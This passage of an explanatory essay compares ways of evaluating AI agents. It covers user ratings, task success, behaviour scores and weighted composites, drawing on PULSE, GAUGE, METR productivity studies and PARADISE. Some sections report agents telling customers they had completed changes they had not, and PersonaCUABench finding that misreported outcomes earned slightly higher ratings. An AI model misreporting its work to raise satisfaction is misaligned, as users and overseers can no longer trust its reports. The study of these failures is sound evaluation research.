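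These gains are surprisingly large for such a weak predictor. If $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and ratings, and $\lambda$ has its best value, the new interval should have this width relative to the old one:

$$\sqrt{1 - \rho^2 \frac{N}{N+n}}$$

With a correlation of 0.29 and twenty unrated sessions for each rated one, the result is 0.96, so the interval should shrink by only about 4%. Shrinking it by 40% would take a correlation of about 0.8. At least two things could explain the difference. The ordinary comparison used a subsample of 150 ratings per version, so PULSE may have had more ratings to work with. The researchers may also have trained the random forest on some of the sessions they later used to correct it, which would make its errors look too small. The method is sound, but another team should test its predictor on new sessions before expecting a 40% narrower interval.

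### Benchmark scores and users' ratings

PULSE also allowed the researchers to compare users' opinions with benchmark results. The platform randomly assigned each new conversation to a version of the agent, and in one experiment the versions differed only in the model, Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones have long since overtaken them. Users were 7 to 8 percentage points less satisfied with GPT-5. The researchers then sorted the rated sessions into seven kinds of work and matched each kind with a benchmark. Positive figures in the table favour GPT-5, and negative ones favour Claude Sonnet 4:

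| Kind of work | Benchmark difference | Difference in users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | +21.8% | +4.0% |
| Repairing automated build checks | +28.9% | +24.1% |
| Fixing issues in existing code | +1.8% | +7.5% |
| Fixing vaguely described issues | +15.8% | −6.1% |
| Research | +14.6% | −7.8% |
| Administrative tasks | −0.8% | −4.6% |
| Writing code from scratch | +19.0% | −17.9% |

GPT-5 did better on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of the seven kinds of work. One of those four was administrative tasks, where Claude also did slightly better on the benchmark, so users' preferences differed from the benchmark results for the other three.

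Even this comparison is uncertain, because some kinds of work had as few as 35 ratings. The overall comparison, with at least 150 ratings per model, had a margin of error of about 6 points. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of ratings, so 35 ratings per model would give a margin of about 13 points. By that rough standard, only the differences for build checks and for code from scratch are clear, and they point in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues also report a weak negative correlation between the two columns, but the seven published pairs give a positive one of about 0.3. With so few pairs, neither figure is strong evidence of how benchmarks and ratings are related in general.

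When writing code from scratch, GPT-5 was well ahead on the benchmark, yet users were much less satisfied with it. Building a new program leaves many choices open, and after seeing the result, users may want something they did not mention in their first request. GPT-5 also ran at a high reasoning setting, which may have meant longer waits. A benchmark that scores only the finished code does not account for these new requests or the waiting time.

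### People who don't leave a rating

The correction in PULSE assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. Chen and colleagues checked this by comparing the two groups on all 15 features. The only sizeable difference was that users sent more messages in rated sessions. If you picked one session from each group at random, the rated one would have more messages about two times in three. The researchers conclude that users who don't rate their sessions probably run into problems similar to those of users who do.

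This is somewhat reassuring, but two people whose sessions look identical can have different opinions, and one may have left a rating because of their opinion. Suppose the silent 95% would have given an average of 3.5 stars. The true average would be about 3.53, not 4.07. PULSE would not detect the error if rated and unrated sessions had the same features, and its narrower interval would make the wrong figure look more certain.

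Comparing two versions is safer, because the bias cancels out if the same kinds of people rate both. It does not cancel out if one version drives people away. In rated sessions, users sent an average of 13.5 messages with GPT-5 and 19.2 with Claude Sonnet 4, and 45% of the GPT-5 sessions included a push, compared with 61% for Claude Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues suggest that users were giving up. GPT-5 was even less popular than its ratings indicate if disappointed users also tended to leave without rating, but more popular if satisfied users got what they wanted quickly and left.

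Users' silence can distort the other features too. The language model flagged fewer misunderstandings (18%, compared with 28%) and less unfinished work (35%, compared with 46%) in the GPT-5 sessions, even though users rated those sessions lower. This is plausibly because the language model looked for these faults in users' messages, and people who wrote less also complained less.

A company could investigate this bias by paying a random sample of silent users to answer. Even a few dozen answers would be better evidence about silent users than thousands of predictions based on volunteered ratings.

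### Developers who felt faster than they were

People's reports of their experience can also include factual claims, such as "this saved me time", that may be false. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested such claims in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Developers who could use it mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools available in the first half of 2025.

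The researchers measured the effect as the percentage change in the expected time:

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

The developers forecast that AI would reduce the time they spent on tasks by 24%, and after the study they estimated a reduction of 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

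The developers had some ability to judge time. Their forecasts for individual tasks had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, and the 19% figure is based on hours they logged, which the researchers could compare with screen recordings. But judging the effect of AI is harder than keeping track of how long a task took, because developers also have to imagine how long it would have taken without AI, which nobody observes.

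People may have thought AI made them faster because it made the work feel easier. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, although Becker and colleagues found the evidence unclear on whether they had traded speed for ease. The results from Yu and colleagues fit this explanation, since the chatbot made simple tasks feel easier without clearly making them faster. Using AI didn't correct the mistaken belief that it saved time. In a further experiment, people who had just done two tasks with AI were more inclined to believe this than those who had worked alone, and they chose AI for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for the other group.

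### METR's later studies

The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and to developers who knew their projects extremely well, and it is out of date as an estimate of AI's effect on programmers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and proved difficult to run because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. It had 57 participants, ten of them from the original study. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for those ten, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase, and by 4% for the new recruits, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

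METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged some people from taking part. Some developers ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

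The original trial had some of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. Random assignment made the comparison fair for the tasks in the trial, but the trial did not measure AI's effect on the tasks that developers left out. An outside re-analysis of the later experiment, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a speed-up of about 20% after adjusting for differences between tasks and developers. The author deliberately chose assumptions that favour large speed-ups, so the estimate is better evidence of how much selection could matter than of the true effect.

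Surveys don't require people to give up AI, but they again rely on self-reports, which can be wrong. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They gave lower median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Gains in speed and value can differ because a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but wasn't worth days of work. Only about 2% of the people whom METR emailed took part. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgments, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR was able to inspect public work by two of the seven people who claimed the most extreme gains, and concluded that both had overstated them.

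A newer design gives everyone the same task, so participants can't hold back the tasks that suit AI best. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. People also had less reason to refuse to take part, because everyone had an AI model. But the pilot only compares the two models, so it doesn't measure how much either one helps compared with working without AI.

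### Whether experience is too subjective to count

The objection that people's judgments are subjective and noisy combines two complaints. Judgments are noisy in that one user gives four stars where another gives three for the same service. An evaluator can deal with this by collecting more ratings and assigning users to agents at random, so that strict and generous raters are spread evenly. Judgments are subjective in that they depend on the person, which is appropriate when the evaluator wants to know how the conversation was for that person.

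METR's second experiment supports Jafari Meimandi and colleagues' point that experience determines whether people adopt a system. Many developers turned down paid work because they would have had to do half of it without AI, even though the evidence that AI made them faster was mixed at the time. Their impressions of the tools predicted their choices, whether or not those impressions were correct. Measuring speed alone would not have shown how reluctant they were to give up the tools.

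But a reliable measure of how users feel doesn't show whether the agent did the work. METR's developers felt faster when they were not, and a second survey might well have found the same feeling. A high rating also doesn't prove that the code works or that the help was good for the user in the long run. In the OpenHands sessions, users' ratings correlated only weakly (about 0.12) with whether the session included a push, which is itself only a rough sign of finished work.

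An evaluator can avoid much of this confusion by asking people only about what they can know, such as how frustrated they were, whether they understood the explanation and whether they would use the agent again.

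## Whether success, behaviour and experience move together

Much of the case for measuring task success, behaviour and human experience separately depends on how closely they are correlated. If they always rose and fell together, evaluators could measure only the one that was easiest to measure, usually task success.

Task success and customer satisfaction can move together across agents without moving together across the conversations of any one agent. Suppose agent X succeeds in 80% of its conversations and gets an average rating of 5 out of 7, while agent Y succeeds in 40% and gets an average of 4. Both scores favour X, so an airline could use either to choose between the agents. But suppose also that each agent's average rating is the same for its successful conversations as for its failed ones. A customer's rating then wouldn't help the airline tell whether X had changed that customer's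 booking.

### Satisfying conversations in which the agent failed

Developers often compare versions of an agent by having simulated customers talk to each one and a language model score the transcripts. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) of Amazon examined whether such scores agree with task success. They ran 25 agents built on 13 models through the airline and retail tasks of *τ²-Bench*, producing about 3,700 transcripts.

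They also had three people rate 150 transcripts from the same benchmark without knowing which runs had succeeded. The raters saw only the messages that a customer would see. They rated 40 conversations as satisfying, meaning at least 5 out of 7, and the agent had failed in 23 of them:

$$P(\text{failed} \mid \text{satisfying}) = \frac{23}{40} = 57.5\% \qquad\qquad P(\text{failed}) = \frac{86}{150} = 57.3\%$$

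The 57.5% failure rate in satisfying conversations is high largely because the researchers chose a sample of 86 failures and 64 successes. The agent failed almost as often in the other conversations (63 of 110, or 57.3%), so the panel's satisfaction did not help predict whether the agent had succeeded. The panel's ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return were no better at predicting success.

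With only 40 satisfying conversations, the 57.5% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a weak relation between satisfaction and success is still possible. A strong positive one is unlikely, because their correlation across all 150 conversations was slightly negative, at −0.15. Careless rating doesn't explain this, since the three raters largely agreed.

A more likely explanation is that the raters could not see what the agent had done. In one retail run, a customer asked the agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a purple shirt in size S. The agent said it had made both changes, but one order was still unchanged. The panel gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7, whereas a real customer would discover the error when the wrong shirt arrived.

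Satisfaction and success can also conflict when company policy forbids what the customer wants. A forbidden cancellation, like those Im found, counts as a failure on the test but gives the customer what they wanted.

People can also be satisfied with a wrong answer if they can't check it. Bodhwani and colleagues looked at a separate set of mathematics tutoring conversations. One tutor worked out that each of 11 players makes 30 passes, then gave the total as 165 instead of 330, and was rated 10 out of 10. People rated 31 conversations at least 8 out of 10, and 12 of those (39%) had a wrong answer. The researchers compare this rate with a ceiling of 20% that they chose themselves. Comparing it with the failure rate for all the tutoring conversations would have been more informative.

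The panel members read conversations between the agent and simulated customers, and had nothing at stake themselves. Their instructions were to rate how it felt to be served, not whether the agent had solved the problem. The result is good evidence that a pleasant transcript is a poor guide to success, but weaker evidence about real customers, who know what they wanted and may see whether they got it.

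### A judge that saw the tool calls

Claude Opus 4.8 scored the 25 agents' transcripts in two roles. As a simulated shopper, it received only the messages a shopper would see and rated how the conversation felt. As a supervisor, it also received the tool calls and the customer's goal, with instructions to put following policy and completing the task ahead of good manners.

| | Panel | Imitation shopper | Supervisor |
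|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in conversations it rated well | 57.5% | 32.7% | 20.0% |
| Failure rate in all conversations | 57.3% | 40.2% | 40.2% |
| Preferred the less successful agent, close pairs | – | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| Preferred the less successful agent, other pairs | – | 10.4% | 0.9% |

Conversations that the supervisor rated well failed half as often as conversations in general. The supervisor's average scores put the 25 agents in almost the same order as task success did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates were less than 10 percentage points apart, the supervisor rated the less successful one higher 31% of the time.

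Both results can be true because most pairs of agents were far apart in success rate, with rates running from 28% to 87%. The 25 agents form 300 pairs, two of which tied on success. The supervisor put 27 of the 87 close pairs in the wrong order, but only 2 of the other 211. Overall, it ordered 90% of the pairs correctly, which is enough for a rank correlation of 0.94. But a developer deciding whether to replace last month's version with this month's is usually comparing a close pair, and the correlation greatly overstates how reliably the supervisor orders those.

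The 31% may overstate the supervisor's mistakes, because most of the success rates have a standard error of three or four points, and an agent that appears a few points worse may not be. The interval around the 31% is also wide, from 12% to 50%, and at 50% the supervisor would do no better than chance. On close pairs, the supervisor did no better than the imitation shopper, so seeing the tool calls had no clear benefit there.

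The high correlation also doesn't show that behaviour and experience follow success. The supervisor knew the goal and was told to consider whether the agent had achieved it, so its score was partly an estimate of success. The imitation shopper's ratings are a better test because they covered only how the conversation felt. Their published averages for the 25 agents have a rank correlation with success of about 0.84. This is surprisingly high, given that the ratings of individual conversations separated successes from failures no better than chance.

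### Why averages agree when single conversations don't

A simple model helps to explain the difference. Let $R_{ac}$ be the rating that customer $c$ gives agent $a$:

$$R_{ac} = \mu + \alpha_a + \gamma_c + \varepsilon_{ac}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $\alpha_a$ is how much better or worse than average the agent is to deal with, $\gamma_c$ is how generous the customer is, and $\varepsilon_{ac}$ is everything particular to that conversation. In a single rating, the last two terms can easily hide the agent's contribution. In one of the tests by Bodhwani and colleagues, agents succeeded in 38% of runs with anxious customers and 38% with sceptical ones, but the average ratings for the two groups differed by 1.2 points out of 7.

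If every agent serves the same customers, how generously those customers rate doesn't affect the ranking of the agents' average ratings. Each of the 25 agents also had roughly 148 conversations, and averaging over them shrinks the random part of its rating to about a twelfth of its size in one conversation. If more capable agents are also somewhat more pleasant to deal with, this becomes visible in the averages.

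The panel's ratings fit this explanation to some extent. Bodhwani and colleagues report them for 12 versions of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, four of them deliberately crippled. The panel gave the crippled versions an average of 3.3 out of 7 and the others 4.2, so its ratings were of some use for finding them. But one crippled version scored 4.64, the second-highest rating. It always ran out of steps before it could finish a task, yet each of its messages seemed helpful.

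Averaging does not help when people like an agent for reasons unrelated to success, because this liking is part of $\alpha_a$. The imitation shopper gave almost the same satisfaction score to an agent built on Qwen3-32B (5.60 out of 7) and one built on GPT-5.4 (5.57), although the first succeeded in 37% of its runs and the second in 74%.

### When users phrase the request themselves

Computer-use agents operate a web browser or desktop for someone. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such agents serve different people who want the same thing. In its 74 tasks, agents either find information on live websites or take actions, such as sending an email or booking a stay, on copies of real sites. The language model GPT-5.6-terra played 44 personas, four for each of 11 subject areas: an expert, an older adult, a young adult and a practical user working to a deadline.

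The persona reworded the benchmark's instruction, answered the agent's questions and rated the result from 1 to 5. The agent saw only what the persona told it. Each of nine models attempted every task once with the original instruction and once with each of four personas, for a total of 3,330 runs. Average task completion fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the personas.

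Part of this fall comes from the scoring, which compares the result with the original instruction even if the persona asked for something else. Li and colleagues examined the 1,230 persona runs that scored lower than the same model had on the original request. In 11.2%, the agent stopped because the user had asked to see a draft or review the work first. In another 17.1%, it missed only requirements that the user had never mentioned. But in 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user had asked for and still got something wrong, so most of the lower scores reflected real failures.

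Users were not always satisfied when the agent completed the task. When the agent fully completed a persona's request, it got the top rating in 62.7% of runs and a rating of 3 or lower in 25.9%. When it fully completed an original request, it got the top rating in 84.1% of runs and 3 or lower in 9.5%. An agent can pass the checker by following the original instruction, even if the answer doesn't suit the person who asked.

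The simulated users still rated fully successful runs clearly higher than the rest. Across the four kinds of persona, fully successful runs averaged between 4.0 and 4.5, while the others averaged between 2.8 and 3.4. These ratings were more strongly related to success than the panel's were, perhaps because the simulated users knew the original instruction when they rated the runs.

Ratings also depended on when users gave them. Among failed tasks that required an action, users believed the agent had done the job in 56% of runs when it reported back, but in 27% after they saw what had changed on the site. Some of this drop is misleading, because users who had asked the agent to stop before the final step then marked it down for not finishing. Even so, an evaluator who asks for a rating at the end of a chat will often get it before the user knows whether the agent succeeded.

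Honest reporting may lower an agent's satisfaction score. Li and colleagues looked at 205 lower-scoring action runs in which the agent had not stopped at the user's request. The average rating was 3.47 when the agent misreported the outcome and 3.13 when it reported accurately. The difference is modest, and the agents were not randomly assigned to misreport.

As in *GAUGE*, completion and satisfaction agree much better when averaged for whole agents. Across the nine models, the published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.93 between the two on persona requests. The agreement disappears across different kinds of work. Agents completed about 37% of the productivity tasks but got an average rating of 4.5, while on technology tasks they completed 62% and got 3.4. The productivity tasks all involved actions whose results the users had not yet checked, whereas the technology tasks were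 searches for information, which users could read immediately.

All these ratings came from a language model. Two people rated a sample of the same runs, and each matched the simulated user's score exactly only about 37% of the time, though they were within one point in almost 80% of cases. The simulated ratings could also be erratic. When an older user asked to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer, two agents prepared the offer and stopped, but one received 5 out of 5 and the other 2. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings cannot replace feedback from real users.

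### Choosing between agents with matched scores

Another way to test whether one score is enough is to match two agents on it and ask people which they prefer. Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025) did this with older models on *τ-bench* in *PIPA*, a framework now called AURA. They scored four aspects of behaviour: whether the agent's intermediate steps fitted the request, how few tool calls it wasted, whether it gave the customer the information they needed, and whether it followed policy.

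Behaviour and success were related across the nine models tested. The average of the four behaviour scores had a rank correlation with success of about 0.65 on the airline tasks and 0.67 on the retail tasks. These figures are rough because there were so few models. There was also at least one large exception, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which came third of nine for behaviour on the retail tasks but eighth for success.

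Sixteen people then compared pairs of conversations and chose the more satisfying one. In half the comparisons, both agents had a success rate of 26%, but one had better behaviour scores, and participants tended to prefer it. In the other half, the agents had the same overall score but success rates of 15% and 36%, and participants tended to prefer the more successful one. Both results were statistically significant. Participants most often gave concise answers and a completed task as the reasons for their choices.

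The comparison between agents with equal success rates is good evidence that a success rate leaves out something people care about. The agents were equal only on average, though, so one may have succeeded where the other failed in a particular pair. The other comparison is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues had included success in the overall score, so the less successful agent must have scored higher on behaviour. But its main advantage was in its intermediate steps, which the participants probably could not see. The more successful agent was slightly ahead on policy and useful information, so its visible behaviour may have won it some of the votes.

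Like the *GAUGE* panel, these participants read conversations with simulated customers, but success influenced their choices more than it influenced the panel's ratings. This may be because, unlike the panel, they knew what the customer wanted and compared two conversations about the same request, which removed differences between customers.

### Correlations in usability research

Usability researchers have disagreed for decades about whether their measures correlate. In a review of 57 studies, Nielsen and Levy found that users preferred the system they performed best with in about three-quarters of cases. This is the closest equivalent in the older literature to choosing between agents, and it means that someone choosing by performance alone would have missed the users' favourite about one time in four.

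In *Measuring usability* (Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk, 2000), 87 people solved 20 information-retrieval tasks about programming problems. The time they took had a negligible correlation with the quality of their solutions. The paper recommends measuring effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction separately. *A Method to Standardize Usability Metrics Into a Single Score* (Sauro and Kindlund, 2005) argues for combining the three, because they were correlated in 1,860 observations of people doing tasks.

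For *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law (2007) requested raw data for 386 studies and obtained usable data for 73. The average correlation was 0.25 between effectiveness and efficiency, 0.20 between efficiency and satisfaction, and 0.16 between effectiveness and satisfaction. Effectiveness therefore accounted for less than 3% of the variation in satisfaction (0.16 squared). The correlation between these two measures was still positive in 86% of the studies, so the relation was weak but fairly consistent.

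The correlations also depended on what the researchers measured. Mistakes made during the task correlated with efficiency at 0.44, partly because many of them directly took up time, while mistakes in the final result correlated with it at only 0.16. Six studies judged the quality of the outcome or used an expert's assessment, and none of them found a significant relation between effectiveness and efficiency. This is a reason to expect weaker correlations for agents that write reports or design graphics than for agents that change bookings.

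The correlation between completing a task and being satisfied was much higher in the 90 usability tests in *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics*. It was 0.51 when people rated each task after doing it, but 0.24 when they gave the whole session one rating at the end, which can't distinguish the tasks that went well from those that didn't.

*Usability and User Experience Design and Evaluation* (2021), a handbook chapter, describes this later work as a replication of Hornbæk and Law's, but the two studies covered different kinds of task. The later study mostly used short office tasks with a definite end, such as submitting an expense report, while Hornbæk and Law's sample ranged from clicking on targets to writing privacy policies. The low correlations in Hornbæk and Law's study are therefore compatible with the higher ones in the 90 tests, and an evaluator should expect the higher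 ones only when tasks are simple and each is rated immediately afterwards.

Most of these correlations compare people or tasks within a study, so they can't show whether a more successful system is generally more satisfying. Nielsen and Levy examined that question more directly in their review and found that the more successful system was also more satisfying about three times in four, which is closer to the results for agents.

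### Comparisons for which one score is enough

A success score is enough to eliminate clearly weaker agents when all the candidates do the same tasks for the same kinds of customer. In *GAUGE*, when two agents' success scores differed by at least 10 points, the more successful agent also got the higher satisfaction score from the imitation shopper in about 90% of pairs. An airline with 25 candidates could shortlist them on success alone, at the risk of occasionally dropping one that customers would have liked better.

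If two agents on the shortlist are within a few points of each other, their success rates often can't show which is better, and choosing the wrong one makes little difference to the number of tasks completed. People may still strongly prefer one of them, as the comparison of agents with equal success rates suggests. Measuring behaviour and experience is therefore most useful where success scores are close, and the airline needs to do it for only a few agents.

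Ranking agents also doesn't show whether any of them is good enough. If all 25 candidates change bookings without the customer's confirmation, the one with the highest success rate does too. Even if behaviour and success were perfectly correlated, the airline would still have to check the winner's behaviour.

Evaluators also can't substitute one score for another when the tasks or customers differ. An agent with a satisfaction score of 4.5 for sending emails and 3.4 for technical research isn't necessarily better at emails. Even if average ratings are a good guide to which agent to buy, an airline can't use one customer's rating to decide whether a particular booking needs checking.

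A correlation may also weaken once developers train agents to raise one of the scores, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend first running the expensive check against task success on a representative set of agents, to learn which differences the cheap score can detect. Developers can then rely on the cheap score for those differences, and repeat the check when they change the judge or the simulated customers, or when the candidates become too similar to tell apart.

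## Ways of combining several scores into one

An airline that has measured task success, behaviour and human experience may still not know which agent to use. Suppose its tests give these invented scores for the two versions of its agent:

| | Task success | Behaviour | Human experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Version B | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Success is the share of conversations that end with the right booking, and behaviour is the share in which the agent kept every rule. Experience is the customers' average rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Version A leads on success and version B on the other two, so the airline has to decide how much success it would give up for better behaviour and experience. It can estimate this trade-off from users' ratings, set it directly, multiply the scores, or use a rule that doesn't let a good score offset a bad one.

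### Learning the weights from users' ratings

Walker and colleagues designed PARADISE for this kind of conflict. Earlier researchers had compared two spoken agents that gave out train times. One checked what it had heard before going on, while the other went straight to its next question and left the user to object. The checking agent succeeded more often, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the researchers had no way to tell which mattered more. PARADISE defines performance as success minus costs, with weights that come from users' satisfaction:

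$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

Here $\kappa$ (kappa) measures task success, and each $c_i$ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number used to repair misunderstandings. The weights are $\alpha$ and $w_i$, and $\mathcal{N}$ puts $\kappa$ and the costs on a common scale.

To calculate kappa, the evaluator gives each user a scenario, such as finding an evening train from Turin to Milan. The user and the agent have to exchange four details: the two cities, the part of the day and the departure time. The evaluator then compares the details they exchanged with those in the scenario:

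$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

$P(A)$ is the share of details that match, and $P(E)$ is the share that would match by chance. In Walker and colleagues' made-up data for 100 conversations per agent, the checking agent gets 79.5% of the details right and the quick agent gets 59%. Chance agreement is 7.9%, so the agents' kappas are 0.777 and 0.555, respectively.

The correction for chance allows comparisons between easy and hard tasks, but it depends on how the evaluator defines chance agreement. The 7.9% figure comes from pooling all fourteen possible values, which treats "Milan" as a possible answer to a question about the time. Walker and colleagues note that pooling can inflate kappa. If the evaluator instead calculates chance agreement separately for each detail and averages the results, chance agreement rises to about 32%, and the kappas fall to about 0.70 and 0.40.

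Kappa counts only the misunderstandings that remain at the end, since those the user corrects add to the costs. An agent also scores the same on kappa for suggesting a slow train as for suggesting an express. Walker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The next step is to convert each measure to a z-score, which is its distance from the sample average in standard deviations:

$$\mathcal{N}(x) = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma_x}$$

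In the example, conversations average 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9, so a conversation of 23 utterances has a normalised score of −0.83. Without normalisation, a duration in seconds would need a different weight from the same duration in minutes.

Finally, a linear regression finds the weights that best predict users' satisfaction. With ratings from 16 invented users, the number of utterances drops out because it largely duplicates the number of repairs, leaving:

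$$\text{Performance} = 0.40\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - 0.78\,\mathcal{N}(\text{repairs})$$

The checking agent's higher success adds about 0.10 to its average score, but its repairs subtract 0.54, for a total of −0.44. The quick agent scores 0.44. In the invented data, this difference falls just short of statistical significance. Once developers have the weights, they can score new conversations without asking for ratings, or score part of a conversation, such as the exchange in which the agent corrects the departure city.

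### Whether learned weights carry over

Walker and colleagues warned against assuming that a formula fitted to one agent or task would suit another. Hajdinjak and Mihelič's results in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006) support this warning. They tested two versions of a spoken weather service, with a hidden person doing the speech recognition, on 76 and 68 users. In the first experiment, satisfaction depended mainly on how often the system had no information to give. In the second, it depended on time taken, task success and how often the system checked earlier details. The formulas fitted to the two experiments had no predictor in common. They explained 58% and 26% of the variation in satisfaction, or 44% and 18% before the researchers removed outliers.

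Success probably had little influence in these experiments because it hardly varied. When a person did the listening, kappa averaged 0.94 and 0.98. A regression weight depends on how much a factor varied in the sample as well as how much people care about it. If every agent in an airline's test booked the right flight, the regression would show no effect of success, even though a customer booked onto the wrong flight would care a great deal.

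*PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus* (Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues, 2011) applied the method to phone calls in which people ordered books from a librarian. Success and costs alone did not predict satisfaction well. The share of requested books that the librarian identified significantly predicted satisfaction in the 50 calls used to build the model, but not in the 26 held back to test it. The call with the lowest success (62.5%) had the highest satisfaction score, 4.7 out of 5. Other features helped predict satisfaction, such as how often the two people talked over each other outside the book requests, which may be a sign of rapport.

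This was a weak test of PARADISE, though. Librarians found more than 90% of the books, and the satisfaction scores all lay between 3.8 and 4.7, so there was little variation to explain. The scores also came from annotators who listened to the recordings, not from the callers. The model had too many predictors for so few calls. When Passonneau and colleagues refitted it to the 26 test calls, its 15 predictors explained 79% of the variation, but 15 columns of random numbers would explain 60% on average.

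In a recent application, *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) asked programmers to work out with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot whether a medical records program met requirements drawn from a US health privacy law. The regression, based on 32 conversations, kept three of 21 candidate predictors. Users were more satisfied when Copilot wrote shorter answers, spent fewer turns supplying information and took more initiative.

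The researchers removed task success last from their set of predictors, and they take this to mean that being right did not predict satisfaction. The evidence for this is weak. Removing task success lowered the explained variation from about 47% to 42%, and with only 32 conversations, the analysis could easily have excluded a real but modest effect. The success measure is also unclear, since its values run up to 1.80 and kappa can't exceed 1.

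More worryingly, participants agreed with over 90% of Copilot's assessments, although many of these contradicted the experts. For example, one requirement called for a procedure for creating passwords. Copilot pointed to code for resetting them, and the participant strongly agreed. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn developers not to optimise an agent to score well on their formula, because the agent's wrong answers would become more convincing.

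An evaluator can't use PARADISE alone to detect that users were satisfied for bad reasons, because its regression treats satisfaction as the correct answer and only finds what predicts it. The researchers needed the experts' answers to know that participants were wrong.

The satisfaction score may combine several different qualities. The standard PARADISE survey adds up answers to eight questions, including whether the system was easy to understand and whether the person would use it regularly. Hajdinjak and Mihelič cite Hone and Graham's objection that such a total is meaningless unless all the questions measure the same quality. In Hajdinjak and Mihelič's own experiments, different questions had different predictors.

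### Choosing the weights in advance

An evaluator who doesn't want to rely on satisfaction can choose the weights directly. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose doing this with four scores between 0 and 1: technical performance ($T$), human-centred measures ($H$), stability over time ($R$) and fit with the organisation's rules and workflow ($C$).

$$U = w_T T + w_H H + w_R R + w_C C, \qquad w_T + w_H + w_R + w_C = 1$$

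For critical uses such as clinical decision support, they suggest weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.25, and say evaluators should adjust them to the domain and its tolerance for risk. In their example, a system scores 0.9 on technical performance but 0.2 on both human-centred measures and stability, which gives a total of 0.55. They say this total correctly indicates possible problems in use.

They don't state the system's fourth score. The other three contribute:

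$$0.30 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.20 \times 0.2 = 0.36$$

The remaining 0.19 comes from the fourth score, which must be $0.19 / 0.25 = 0.76$. So the system fits its organisation quite well, and more than a third of its total comes from a score the reader never sees. If the fourth score were also 0.2, the total would be 0.41. An evaluator who publishes a weighted sum should publish every score that goes into it.

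A weighted sum also lets a strength make up for any weakness. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools in conversation, gives correctness a weight of 0.30 in its dialogue quality score. Consistency, relevance and efficiency get 0.20 each, and adaptability gets 0.10. In principle, a dialogue with a completely wrong answer could still score 0.70. The benchmark reports task success separately to guard against this.

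For the airline, let $w$ be the weight on success, with the rest split equally between behaviour and experience:

$$U_A = 0.90w + 0.55(1-w) \qquad\qquad U_B = 0.75w + 0.825(1-w)$$

Version A leads only if its advantage on success outweighs its disadvantage on the rest:

$$0.15w > 0.275(1-w) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w > \frac{0.275}{0.425} \approx 0.65$$

With three equal weights, B wins by 0.80 to 0.67. For A to win, success must weigh more than 0.70 if all the remaining weight goes to behaviour, or more than about 0.57 if it all goes to experience. B therefore wins whenever success weighs less than about 0.57, and A wins whenever it weighs more than 0.70. Between those values, the winner depends on how the airline divides the remaining weight between behaviour and experience.

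Errors in the scores can matter just as much. If A's true success rate is 0.87 and B's is 0.78, the break-even weight rises from 0.65 to 0.75. If the true rates are 0.93 and 0.72, the weight falls to 0.57. The method of converting ratings to scores has a smaller effect here. The experience scores of 0.60 and 0.80 could come from average ratings of 3.4 and 4.2 stars, with one star counted as zero. Dividing the stars by five instead would give scores of 0.68 and 0.84, and the break-even weight would fall from 0.65 to 0.63.

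### Multiplying the scores

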